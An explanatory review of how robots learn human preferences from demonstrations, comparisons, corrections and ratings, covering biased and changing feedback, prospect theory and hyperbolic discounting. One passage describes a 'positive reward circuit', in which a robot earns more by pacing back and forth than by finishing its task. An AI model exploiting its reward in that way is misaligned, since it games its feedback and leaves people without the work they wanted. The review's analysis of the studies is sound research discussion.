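# How robots learn from people whose preferences are biased and change over time

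## How a robot learns what a person wants

Preference learning is the branch of robotics that studies how robots can adapt to the people who use them. A robot arm can carry a cup of coffee across a desk along thousands of paths, and people disagree about which is best. One person wants the arm to stay well clear of the open laptop, while another just wants the coffee quickly. Engineers could program these preferences by hand, but this is very hard for complex tasks and would have to be repeated for every user, as Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*. Instead, the robot usually infers the preferences from what the person does.

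The arm, the cup and the laptop are a stock example in this literature, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate the scene in detail in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They store each trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one trip of the arm, as 21 waypoints. They describe each trajectory by its features, the measurable properties that a person might care about: how far the cup stays from the laptop, how high it travels above the table, how far it stays from the person and how upright it remains. They also put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on the table, and the robot has to learn that the simulated person does not care about these objects.

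A reward function turns the features into a single score. In its most common form it is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + ...

The weights represent how much the person values each feature. For example, a whole trip might be scored from 0 to 1 on two features, clearance from the laptop and speed. A detour around the laptop scores 0.8 for clearance and 0.4 for speed, and the direct path scores 0.3 and 0.9. A careful user with weights of 5 and 1 prefers the detour, which is worth 5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 4.4, to the direct path, which is worth 2.4. A hurried user with weights of 1 and 3 prefers the direct path, which is worth 3.0, to the detour, which is worth 2.0.

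Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, so that a robot could learn tasks for which nobody had listed the features beforehand. But the weighted sum is still widely used, including by Merker and colleagues, and it lets anyone see a change in the person's wishes by looking at the weights.

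### Where the evidence comes from

The robot knows the features and has to estimate the weights from several kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, the person steers the arm through the whole task. In a comparison query, the person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In a physical correction, the person pushes or pulls the arm while it is doing the task by itself, so the correction covers only part of the trajectory. In a rating, the person gives a single trajectory a number, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10.

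A robot can learn a lot from demonstrations, but an arm with seven joints is awkward to steer, and a clumsy demonstration can misrepresent what the person wants. Comparing two trips takes the person little effort, but the robot learns only which one they prefer.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can treat nearly all of these signals as choices from a set of options. For a comparison query, the set is the two trajectories on display. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have steered instead. A person who presses the off switch chooses an arm that stops over an arm that carries on with its plan. The set of options affects what the robot can learn from a choice. If two paths both keep the cup perfectly upright, the robot learns nothing from the answer about how much uprightness matters. If they differ, and the person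 never makes mistakes, one answer cuts the space of possible weights in half. Metz and colleagues later compared six types of feedback across ten simulated environments and found that the types were broadly competitive and that none was best in all of them.

### From an answer to an estimate

People do make mistakes, so the robot needs a rule for how much to trust an answer. The standard rule is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. For two options A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, it gives the probability that the person picks A:

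P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B)))

Here b is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With b = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. If either b or the gap is 0, the answer is a coin flip. Otherwise, the error rate falls toward zero as b grows. These probabilities depend only on the product of b and the gap, so doubling all the weights while halving b leaves them unchanged. Designers therefore usually restrict the size of the weights or fix b in advance.

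The formula has some appeal as a model of people because it predicts that most mistakes happen when the options are nearly equal and a mistake matters little. Jeon and colleagues also justify it formally. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available by some set amount on average, the noisily rational model is the description that assumes the least beyond that (the "maximum entropy" distribution).

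The robot uses the formula to infer the user's weights from their answers. It starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying every probability by how likely that answer would have been under those weights, then rescaling so that the total is 1. Suppose the robot has narrowed the user down to the careful person or the hurried person described above, at even odds, and b is 1. It asks the user to choose between the detour and the direct path. The careful person would pick the detour 88% of the time (a gap of 2), and the hurried person 27% of the time (a gap of −1). If the user picks the detour, the probability of "careful" rises from 50% to 77%. A second pick of the detour raises it to 91%. If the user then picks the direct path, it falls to 64%. In practice the robot does this over a continuous range of weights. It can also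 choose its questions, and Merker and colleagues have it ask whichever comparison it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

Corrections allow a quicker method. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, take the push, bend the planned trajectory smoothly around the point of contact, and treat the result as the trip the person would have preferred. The robot then adjusts each weight:

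new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the preferred trip − feature on the planned trip)

Say the robot holds the hurried user's weights, 1 for clearance and 3 for speed, and plans the direct path. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, which raises clearance from 0.3 to 0.7 but also lowers speed from 0.9 to 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the robot raises its weight on clearance to 1.2 and lowers its weight on speed to 2.95, even though the user may not have meant to change the speed. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they address it by updating only the weight on the feature that the person most probably meant to change.

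More recent work infers less from the corrected path and more from when the person made the correction. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people and assumed only that each corrected path was better than the one it replaced, not that it was ideal. They also drew comparisons from the moments before the correction, assuming that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting worse until they stepped in. Comparisons from after the correction were better for inferring the person's goal, while those from before it did well at predicting corrections.

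### Noise and bias

The method makes two assumptions that don't appear as terms in the formula. The first is that errors are random, so each answer is independent of the earlier ones, and the person is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options. The second is that the weights are fixed. The robot uses the same weights for every answer when it multiplies the probabilities together, so the order of the answers makes no difference. In the example above, two picks of the detour followed by one of the direct path gave 64% for "careful". The same three answers would give 64% in any order, even if two of them were a year old.

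Researchers know that these are simplifications. Losey and colleagues write that what a person wants can change "even day-to-day", but they hold the weights constant in their model. This seems harmless for a task that lasts under a minute, but it is much less safe for a robot that pools a household's answers over months. The assumption of random errors is also a simplification. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person who fits the noisily rational model perfectly would need a perfect estimate of each option's reward, and would make mistakes only when choosing between options. Simulations cannot settle whether people fit this model, because a simulation with random errors shows only how well a robot learns when the assumption is true. Before they turned to real participants, Merker and colleagues drew their simulated person's answers from the same family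 of formulas that the robot used to interpret them. Metz and colleagues added random noise to their simulated feedback to make it imperfect, and noted that real feedback may contain biases.

More data averages out noise but not bias. Consider a person with b = 1 who unconsciously adds 0.5 to the reward of whichever option comes second. If the robot shows two equally good paths, the person picks the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The share of "second" answers will probably be within ten points of 62% after 100 such questions and within one point after 10,000, so asking more questions doesn't bring it to 50%. A robot that doesn't account for the habit will become more and more certain that the second path is worth 0.5 more than the first. If its software always shows the detour second, that 0.5 ends up in the weight on laptop clearance, and the arm starts making detours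 that nobody wants.

A person who is noisy but not biased misleads the robot less. Someone with b = 0.5 and a real reward gap of 1 also splits their answers 62 to 38, but in favour of the option they prefer, so with enough answers the robot learns which option that is. However, the robot sees the same split in both cases, and would also see it from an unbiased person with b = 1 and a true gap of 0.5.

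Bias from the order of the options is fairly easy to deal with, since the robot controls the order and can vary it. A bias about the features themselves is harder to isolate. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people tend to give too much weight to rare bad outcomes. Someone who does this will lean against any path with a small risk of a spill, wherever it appears on the screen.

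### When a preference seems to change

Assuming fixed weights causes a different problem. Suppose a user picks the detour throughout March, then starts picking the direct path in April. A robot that assumes fixed weights can only treat the April answers as errors. But a robot that assumes the user's taste has changed may also be wrong, because at least four things can produce this pattern.

The user's taste may really have changed. In that case, the user cares less about the laptop than before, and the March answers now give the robot the wrong weights.

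The user may instead have learned something. After a month of watching the arm, they know that it never hits the laptop, so the detour looks pointless to them, though they want the laptop safe as much as ever. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe people as having internal models of the robot, the world and their own preferences, which they revise with experience. For instance, a new operator underestimates the arm's inertia until they see it lag behind their commands. People may also find out that they enjoy something only by trying it. Whether their preference changed or they discovered one they already had is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on whether the weights represent what the person wants today or what they would want with full experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*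 concludes that a robot cannot in general infer a person's full preferences just from knowing that they are getting better at a task. The robot also needs some indication of how they rank the options other than the best one.

A third possibility is that the situation changed and the user's preferences did not. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that context often alters how much a feature matters without changing the underlying preference. For example, a full mug near a laptop is a danger, but an empty one is not. The robot learns these effects of context separately from the user's preferences, by showing the user two scenes and asking in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. With simulated users, this approach needed a tenth as many questions about preferences as methods that learned the effect of context implicitly. In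 a user study, 12 people taught the robot their own contextual rules. However, a robot that cannot represent how full the mug is cannot distinguish a change in the mug from a change in the user's preferences.

Finally, when the evidence is ratings, the user may be using the scale differently. The same detour gets an 8 in March and a 6 in April because the user saw a much smoother trip in between and now keeps the high marks for that. Health researchers have studied this effect for decades under the name "response shift". *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a study of Dutch happiness surveys, cites a person who rated their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain at 5 after the far worse pain of a kidney stone.

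Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that looked for response shifts. They separate recalibration, where the person's internal standard moves, from reprioritization, where the importance of the components changes, which in a robot's terms is a change in the weights. Of the 150 studies, 130 found a response shift, although only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. Recalibration effects were typically 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations, while changes in importance or in the meaning of the concept itself rarely exceeded 0.15. *Response shifting*, a more recent synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, links recalibration to comparisons with one's own earlier state or with people in poorer health. None of this research is about robots, and the effect sizes may well not carry over,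 but it does suggest that a robot that tracks a user through ratings alone could easily mistake a change in how the user applies the rating scale for a change in preference.

Comparison queries partly avoid this problem. If a user rates everything two points lower than before, the difference between any two trajectories stays the same, and the formula uses only that difference. Comparisons don't help the robot distinguish between the other three explanations. The robot needs information beyond the user's answer to do that, such as whether the cup was full or how many trips the user had already watched.

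## Evidence that people's feedback to robots is systematically biased

People judge a robot partly against its past behaviour, and they tend to praise more than they criticise. Several independent studies support each of these patterns. There is less evidence that people want a robot to behave differently from how they behave themselves, and the least evidence that the order in which people see robots affects their ratings. Most of the experiments were small, and many used animated characters or simulators instead of physical robots. Robot designers still often assume that feedback is free of these biases. For example, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, published in February 2026, describes a method that assumes people's feedback reflects their true idea of safety, and calls it an open challenge to understand when biases arise and how to correct for them.

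### Judging a robot against its own past

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rate an action on its own merits or against what the learner usually does. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on the green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between punishment (scolding or a mild electric shock) and reward (praise or treats), and the researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

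Each trainer watched three walks. In the last one, every trainer saw the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The first two walks differed between groups. One group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, one saw the passable route, and one saw the shortest safe route. The researchers had programmed all the walks in advance, so the ratings had no effect on the dog. If people rated actions on their merits, the three groups should have given similar ratings to the first step of the last walk. They did not:

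| Dog's behaviour in the first two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Ratings from the group that had seen bad behaviour were significantly above zero (p < 0.05), while those from the other two groups were significantly below zero. The group that had seen bad behaviour also differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01).

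MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part in the experiment. The test statistic for the "passable" group (Z = −3.15) is possible only with at least ten people in that group, but the sample may not have been much larger. They also told trainers beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so the label may have contributed to the effect.

Trainers in earlier experiments gave less and less feedback as training went on, which hinted at this pattern. If people mainly reward improvement, they have less to reward once the learner is good. But the trainers may simply have been getting tired, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) gives boredom and fatigue as examples of why feedback declines. In the dog experiment, fatigue could explain fewer or weaker ratings, but not why one group rewarded a step that the others punished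 after the same number of walks.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

feedback = value of the action − average value of what the learner usually does in that situation

Suppose the passable step is worth 6. Under the formula, it earns +4 if the dog's usual behaviour is worth 2, and −2 if it is worth 8. A dog that always takes the passable route should get 0, but trainers who had seen such a dog gave a median of −23.5. They were at least as harsh as trainers who had watched a good dog get worse. So the experiment is good evidence that people reward improvement, but the formula describes their feedback only roughly. Perhaps the trainers also compared the dog with the best route they could imagine, or lost patience with a dog that didn't improve.

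Whether policy-dependent feedback counts as a mistake depends on how the learner interprets it. Professional animal trainers learn to reward a small improvement only until the animal has adopted it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments from 2015 in which people trained virtual animals, and their feedback was more like a comment on each action than a reward for the animal to collect. Policy-dependent feedback becomes a problem when a robot treats it as a fixed score for each action, because the same action gets a good score early in training and a bad one later.

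MacGlashan and colleagues showed a related problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first trained it with TAMER, an established algorithm that treats each rating as a sample of the action's fixed reward. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of how good staying still was. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the robot's current behaviour, so any reward makes the action more likely. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

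*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people corrected a physical robot arm earlier when it was more competent. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push the arm whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half. When it moved along short, direct paths, people interrupted the more competent arm with 14% of its planned path left and the less competent one with 5% left. The researchers had expected people to trust a competent robot and wait longer. They suggest that people instead hold it to a higher standard. If so, methods that learn from the timing of corrections, such as Wang and Fitzgerald's, need to take the robot's record into account.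 The evidence is less certain than the p-values imply, because the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections as independent even though each person had made dozens of them.

Wang and colleagues also report that people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the less competent arm and 2.8% with the competent one, but these rates need more caution because they conflict with other numbers in the paper. The less competent arm was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. Missing 11.3% of those would mean about five missed failures per person, or roughly a quarter of the attempts that the person left alone, but the paper gives that share as 4.1%. The numbers fit together if the labels of the two measures have been swapped. In that case, people would have missed 4.1% of the less competent arm's failures and 7.1% of the competent arm's, which reverses the finding. The reported rates of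 unnecessary corrections (9.8% with the competent arm, 2.0% with the other) may have the same problem. The result about timing does not depend on any of these rates.

### More praise than criticism

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes an experiment in which 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error, and the trainers could use the mouse at any time to send her a reward between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of their session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which suggests that they were not just rewarding good performance.

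Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for this bias. Trainers may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, they may have stopped criticizing Sophie because she didn't visibly react to it. If the second explanation is right, the robot's design partly caused the bias.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot picking up a soft toy and moving it to a goal. The robot had a cute face in one round and a plain face in the other. In each round, participants watched two successful attempts and two clear failures, pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. They averaged 2.65 positive responses for every negative one with the cute face and 1.71 with the plain face. Because half of the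 attempts failed, good performance is less likely to explain the excess praise than it would be in an ordinary training session, although even a failed attempt can include some good moves.

The difference between the two faces was not significant (p = 0.061), and the robot's gripper was broken for part of the study. The evidence for an effect of cuteness therefore comes from one inconclusive pilot, while several experiments have found that people generally lean toward praise. Eggers and colleagues also cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly.

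Too much praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot earns +3 for walking toward a door and −1 for walking back. Each round trip earns +2, so a robot that adds up its rewards earns more by walking back and forth forever than by going through the door, which ends the rewards. Researchers call such a loop a "positive reward circuit".

However, designers can't fix this by subtracting the same amount from everyone's feedback. In the dog experiment, two of the three groups mostly punished a step that was acceptable. The 2020 survey also describes four training strategies: some people reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, some use both reward and punishment, and some rarely respond. Silence therefore suggests a mistake if the trainer only rewards, but a correct action if the trainer only punishes. A robot that doesn't know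 which kind of trainer it has can misinterpret the silence in either case.

### Rewards for what the robot should do next

Sophie's trainers also used rewards to give her directions. The software let them attach a reward to a particular object, and the instructions described these rewards as feedback. But 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving a bowl or tray on the shelf doesn't help bake a cake, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that these trainers meant "use this next". Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

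Sophie's learning algorithm credited every reward to what she had just done. If she had turned toward the shelf after putting down the eggs, a reward meant to make her pick up the bowl strengthened the turn instead. This error is a bias rather than noise because it always credits an earlier action with a reward meant for a later one. The evidence comes from one small study, but nearly everyone in it gave a reward meant for a future action at least once.

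The trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, they said they gave more rewards once they realised that Sophie was learning from them. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects after noticing that it made no difference, since the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on. So the decline that other researchers saw does not always occur, and how much feedback people give depends partly on whether they think it is working.

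### Adapting to a robot that isn't learning

People can also be wrong about whether their teaching is working. The review *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies 20 studies of people teaching robots. It places each study on a scale twice, once by how often the robot actually updated what it had learned and once by how often it seemed to the teacher to do so. The scale runs from robots that learn nothing from the session, to those that learn once after the teaching is over, to those that learn after each episode, to those that learn continuously.

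In three of the studies, the robot did not learn, but it appeared to respond, through scripted movements or by looking at the right thing. That appearance was enough to make people modify their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. One of the three, *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014), found that feedback from the robot strongly shaped the movements people used to demonstrate an action. Dallas and colleagues attribute the effect to the robot's gaze, which made it look as if it was learning continuously.

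The robot's behaviour can also affect which examples people choose. In another study in the review, the robot learned only after the session, but it moved to a new position between demonstrations for some participants. Compared with participants whose robot stayed put, they thought their demonstrations were more varied and considered variety more important.

A robot that infers preferences can mistake a teaching technique for a preference. Suppose a user demonstrates how to carry a cup, sees the arm's camera drift away, and lifts the cup much higher the next time to get the robot's attention. If the robot treats the second demonstration as an example of what the user wants, it will put too much weight on height above the table.

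The review is not systematic. Dallas and colleagues took the 195 references of one earlier paper and kept the 20 that met their criteria. Their point about robots that learn nothing rests on only three of these, but two of the experiments described above add some support. The virtual dog ignored its trainers, and Wang and colleagues told participants that the arm was learning from them when it was following a fixed script. In both cases, people's feedback still depended on how well the learner had seemed to be doing.

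### Driving one way and wanting to be driven another

Even a skilful, unexaggerated demonstration can mislead a robot if people do not want it to act as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out quirks in the recorded driving so that nobody would recognise their own. They scored how defensive each style was from features such as distance to the car ahead and speed in turns.

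Overall, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Most of them didn't realise this. In each driving task, between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% identified the wrong style as their own. The style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. So a car that copied its owner would be too aggressive for many of these people, and asking them whether they wanted a car that drove like them wouldn't reveal this, because most would say yes.

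The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another, which involved changing lanes to get around a slowing car, the students on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. Most participants were between 18 and 24, they could choose only among the styles on offer, and the simulator gave them no sensation of motion. The main test also treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent.

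*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a later simulator study of where in its lane an automated car should drive, supports the general point. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to the traffic. Half of the participants noticed the differences between the styles only partially, which may help explain why people are poor at recognising their own. The two studies make it doubtful that a person's driving shows how they want to be driven, but the evidence that people want a more defensive car is weaker. Neither study tested people on a real road.

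### Whether the order of the robots matters

Eggers and colleagues also asked their 14 participants to rate each robot from 1 to 5. The first robot averaged 3.86 and the second 3.35. Half the participants saw the cute face first and half saw the plain one first, so the faces do not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. The cuteness ratings fit this idea. The cute face averaged 3.71 when it came first and 4.29 when it followed the plain one, while the plain face averaged 3.14 when it came first and 2.43 when it followed the cute one. But each of these four averages comes from only seven people. The researchers reported the order effects as a possible flaw in their study and did not test whether they were significant. The ratings of the second robot also varied so widely that the half-point gap between the first and second robots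 could well be due to chance.

A larger study from September 2026, *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), found that the order in which people met two versions of a robot had no systematic effect on their feedback. Thirty-two people each prepared a tray for a patient in a simulated hospital twice, once with a robot that followed them around and kept offering help, and once with a robot that stepped in only when they asked or seemed to need it. Sixteen people started with each version. Of the 29 who had a preference, 13 chose the version they met first and 16 chose the one they met second. People's ratings of their own emotions differed by less than 0.25 points depending on the order. They rated the second robot as slightly more intrusive than the first (2.55 against 2.24 out of 5) and slightly less intelligent (3.56 against 3.78), but these gaps were small compared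 with the differences between individuals.

With 29 people, though, only a large effect would have been detectable in the preferences. The split would have been statistically significant only if at least 21 people had chosen the first robot, or at least 21 the second. A tendency to choose the second option 62% of the time, as in the earlier example of two equally good paths, would probably have gone unnoticed. Both studies also measured people's opinions of a whole session with a robot, and neither tested whether order matters in a comparison query.

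## Models of how a biased person chooses

A robot can account for a person's bias by including it in its model of that person. Researchers usually keep the noisily rational formula and change the rewards that go into it. When an outcome is uncertain, prospect theory replaces its average reward with one that reflects how people perceive risk. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks a reward according to how long it is delayed. When a person misunderstands the robot, the robot works out what that person would expect it to do, given the misunderstanding.

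*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. A learner that assumes only random errors, however large, can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A learner that assumes people tend to underestimate can correct for the error, but its designer has to know about that bias in advance. The next section covers whether a robot could learn the bias from behaviour alone.

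### Risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) considers a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 130 = $104 on average, so the noisily rational model predicts that people will favour it. No value of the rationality coefficient b makes the sure $100 the more likely choice, but people tend to take it.

Kwon and colleagues therefore use cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory transforms both the rewards and the probabilities. For rewards, it uses:

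perceived value of a gain of size G = G^α

perceived value of a loss of size L = −λ × L^β

When α and β are below 1, the difference between $1,000 and $1,010 feels smaller than the difference between $0 and $10. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. For the probability p of a gain, the theory uses:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses is the same, with a constant δ in place of γ. When either constant is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ, and these are still the standard values. If an option has more than two outcomes, the theory ranks them and applies w to the running totals of their probabilities, which is why it is called "cumulative".

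With these values, the sure $100 scores 100^0.88 = 57.5. The $130 prize scores 72.5, but its 80% probability feels like 61%, so the gamble scores about 44. Most of the difference comes from the probabilities. A person who transformed only the rewards would still narrowly favour the gamble, by 58.0 to 57.5. These scores then replace the average rewards in the noisily rational formula. With b = 0.1, the person picks the gamble 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the formula uses average dollar amounts.

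Kwon and colleagues tested the model in a survey of 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late, which would also lead to a fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%, and participants had either eight seconds or unlimited time to decide. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers (for example, the light had turned red for 19 of the 380 who accelerated).

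Most people chose to stop in every condition. This was the better choice when the light turned red 95% of the time, but accelerating had the higher expected reward at 5%. When the researchers made one option much better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Prospect theory matched these choices more closely than the noisily rational model did. The gap between the predicted and actual shares of people who stopped, measured on a logarithmic scale where lower is better, averaged −5.7 for prospect theory and −3.3 for the noisily rational model. The advantage came from the 5% condition, and at 95% the two models did about equally well. The researchers appear to have scored each model on the same answers used to fit it, which favours the more flexible one. Prospect theory has six adjustable numbers and can match almost any split, while the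 noisily rational model has one and can never predict that people will choose the worse option more often than the better one. The survey is good evidence that the noisily rational model fails when risk is involved, but weaker evidence that prospect theory should replace it.

In the second task, a person and a real Fetch robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The researchers first asked 50 people online which tower they would build, and most chose the stable one. In a blog post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers reported that 84% of people chose it in their preliminary studies.

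The researchers' model predicted the stable tower because they had fitted its parameters to people's choices in this task. A robot using the standard 1992 values would have wrongly predicted the other tower. Those values turn 20 points into a score of 14.0 and a 20% chance of 105 points into 15.7. The gamble scores higher because they treat a 20% chance as if it were 26%.

Ten people then worked with the arm in person. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used prospect theory. They chose the stable tower 75% of the time. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable one, so its robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan a new path. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance (both p < 0.05),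 which the researchers took as a sign of safety. People also rated this robot as more efficient, but did not rate it significantly better at understanding them.

So a robot that predicts its partner's choices correctly is more useful, at least in this task. But the experiment doesn't show that the robot needed prospect theory to predict them, because a robot that just counted how often people had built each tower would have made the same prediction.

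An experiment in the appendix is a better test of the theory, because the researchers fitted both models to one game and scored them on another. Seventeen people planned routes through mazes to collect rewards. They saw two versions of each maze with different rewards, and knew they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. Prospect theory predicted their routes in the second game significantly better (p < 0.05). Twelve of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Prospect theory's standard parameter values predict this, because they give a 5% chance the weight of a 13% chance. Fifteen of the 17 also avoided a route that was better on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 10 points. At least ten people must have done both. They gave too much weight to the unlikely outcome, whether it was good or bad, rather than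 being simply cautious or reckless.

In all of these experiments, the robot already knew the rewards and the probabilities. A robot that is learning someone's preferences has to infer the rewards as well, and a wrong model of risk can distort the weights it learns. Suppose a user's penalty for a coffee spill is 10 points and the arm's direct path has a 5% risk of one. The average loss is 0.5 points, but under the standard values it feels like about 2. A robot that assumes the user goes by averages will conclude that the penalty for a spill is about 40 points. That estimate works as long as the risk stays at 5%. On a path with a 50% risk, the robot will expect the user to treat the risk as a loss of 20 points, when it feels like less than half of that.

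Tung and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. When the simulated users followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated the risk parameters together with the weights chose better actions than one that assumed users went by averages. When the users did go by averages, the simpler learner did better, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient. Since the users were simulated, the study cannot show how well real people fit the theory.

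The main recent test with people and a physical robot gives prospect theory little support. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), ten people held the handle of a robot that would either move their hand toward a target or push it sideways. A screen showed the chance of a sideways push, from 10% to 90%, and people decided whether to brace against it. Five braced nearly every time, whatever the chance, and the other five braced more often as the chance rose. At a 10% chance, the second group typically braced in fewer than 10% of the trials, and at high chances, most of them braced more often than the robot pushed.

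Lin and colleagues interpret this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory. But in the standard theory, people give too much weight to small chances, and these participants seemed to give them too little. Their choices are also close to what an unbiased person would do. Bracing takes effort, so it makes sense to do it rarely when a push is unlikely and almost always when a push is likely. The prospect-theory model, with four adjustable parameters, produced much the same curves as a logistic regression with two. Its estimates of how people distort probability also depended heavily on where the fitting procedure started, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. One participant reported always bracing because they trusted themselves more than the robot, which is different from misjudging a probability.

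A robot may not need to know a person's attitude to risk in advance. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) presented an agent that starts without this knowledge and adapts to its partner as they work together. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner, but Smith and Zhang tested it only in simulation.

### Impatience

People usually value a reward less if they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies a reward that is d days away by:

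1 / (1 + k × d)

Here k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 and the person chooses between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110 / 2 = $55 to them today, so they take the $100. If they instead choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the options are worth 100 / 31 = $3.23 and 110 / 32 = $3.44 to them today, so they prefer the $110. When the 30th day comes, they switch to the $100.

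Most learning algorithms instead assume exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor. With a factor of 0.95, the extra day makes the $110 worth $104.50 on the day of the $100. The comparison is the same whether the $100 is available today or in a month, so the person never switches. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

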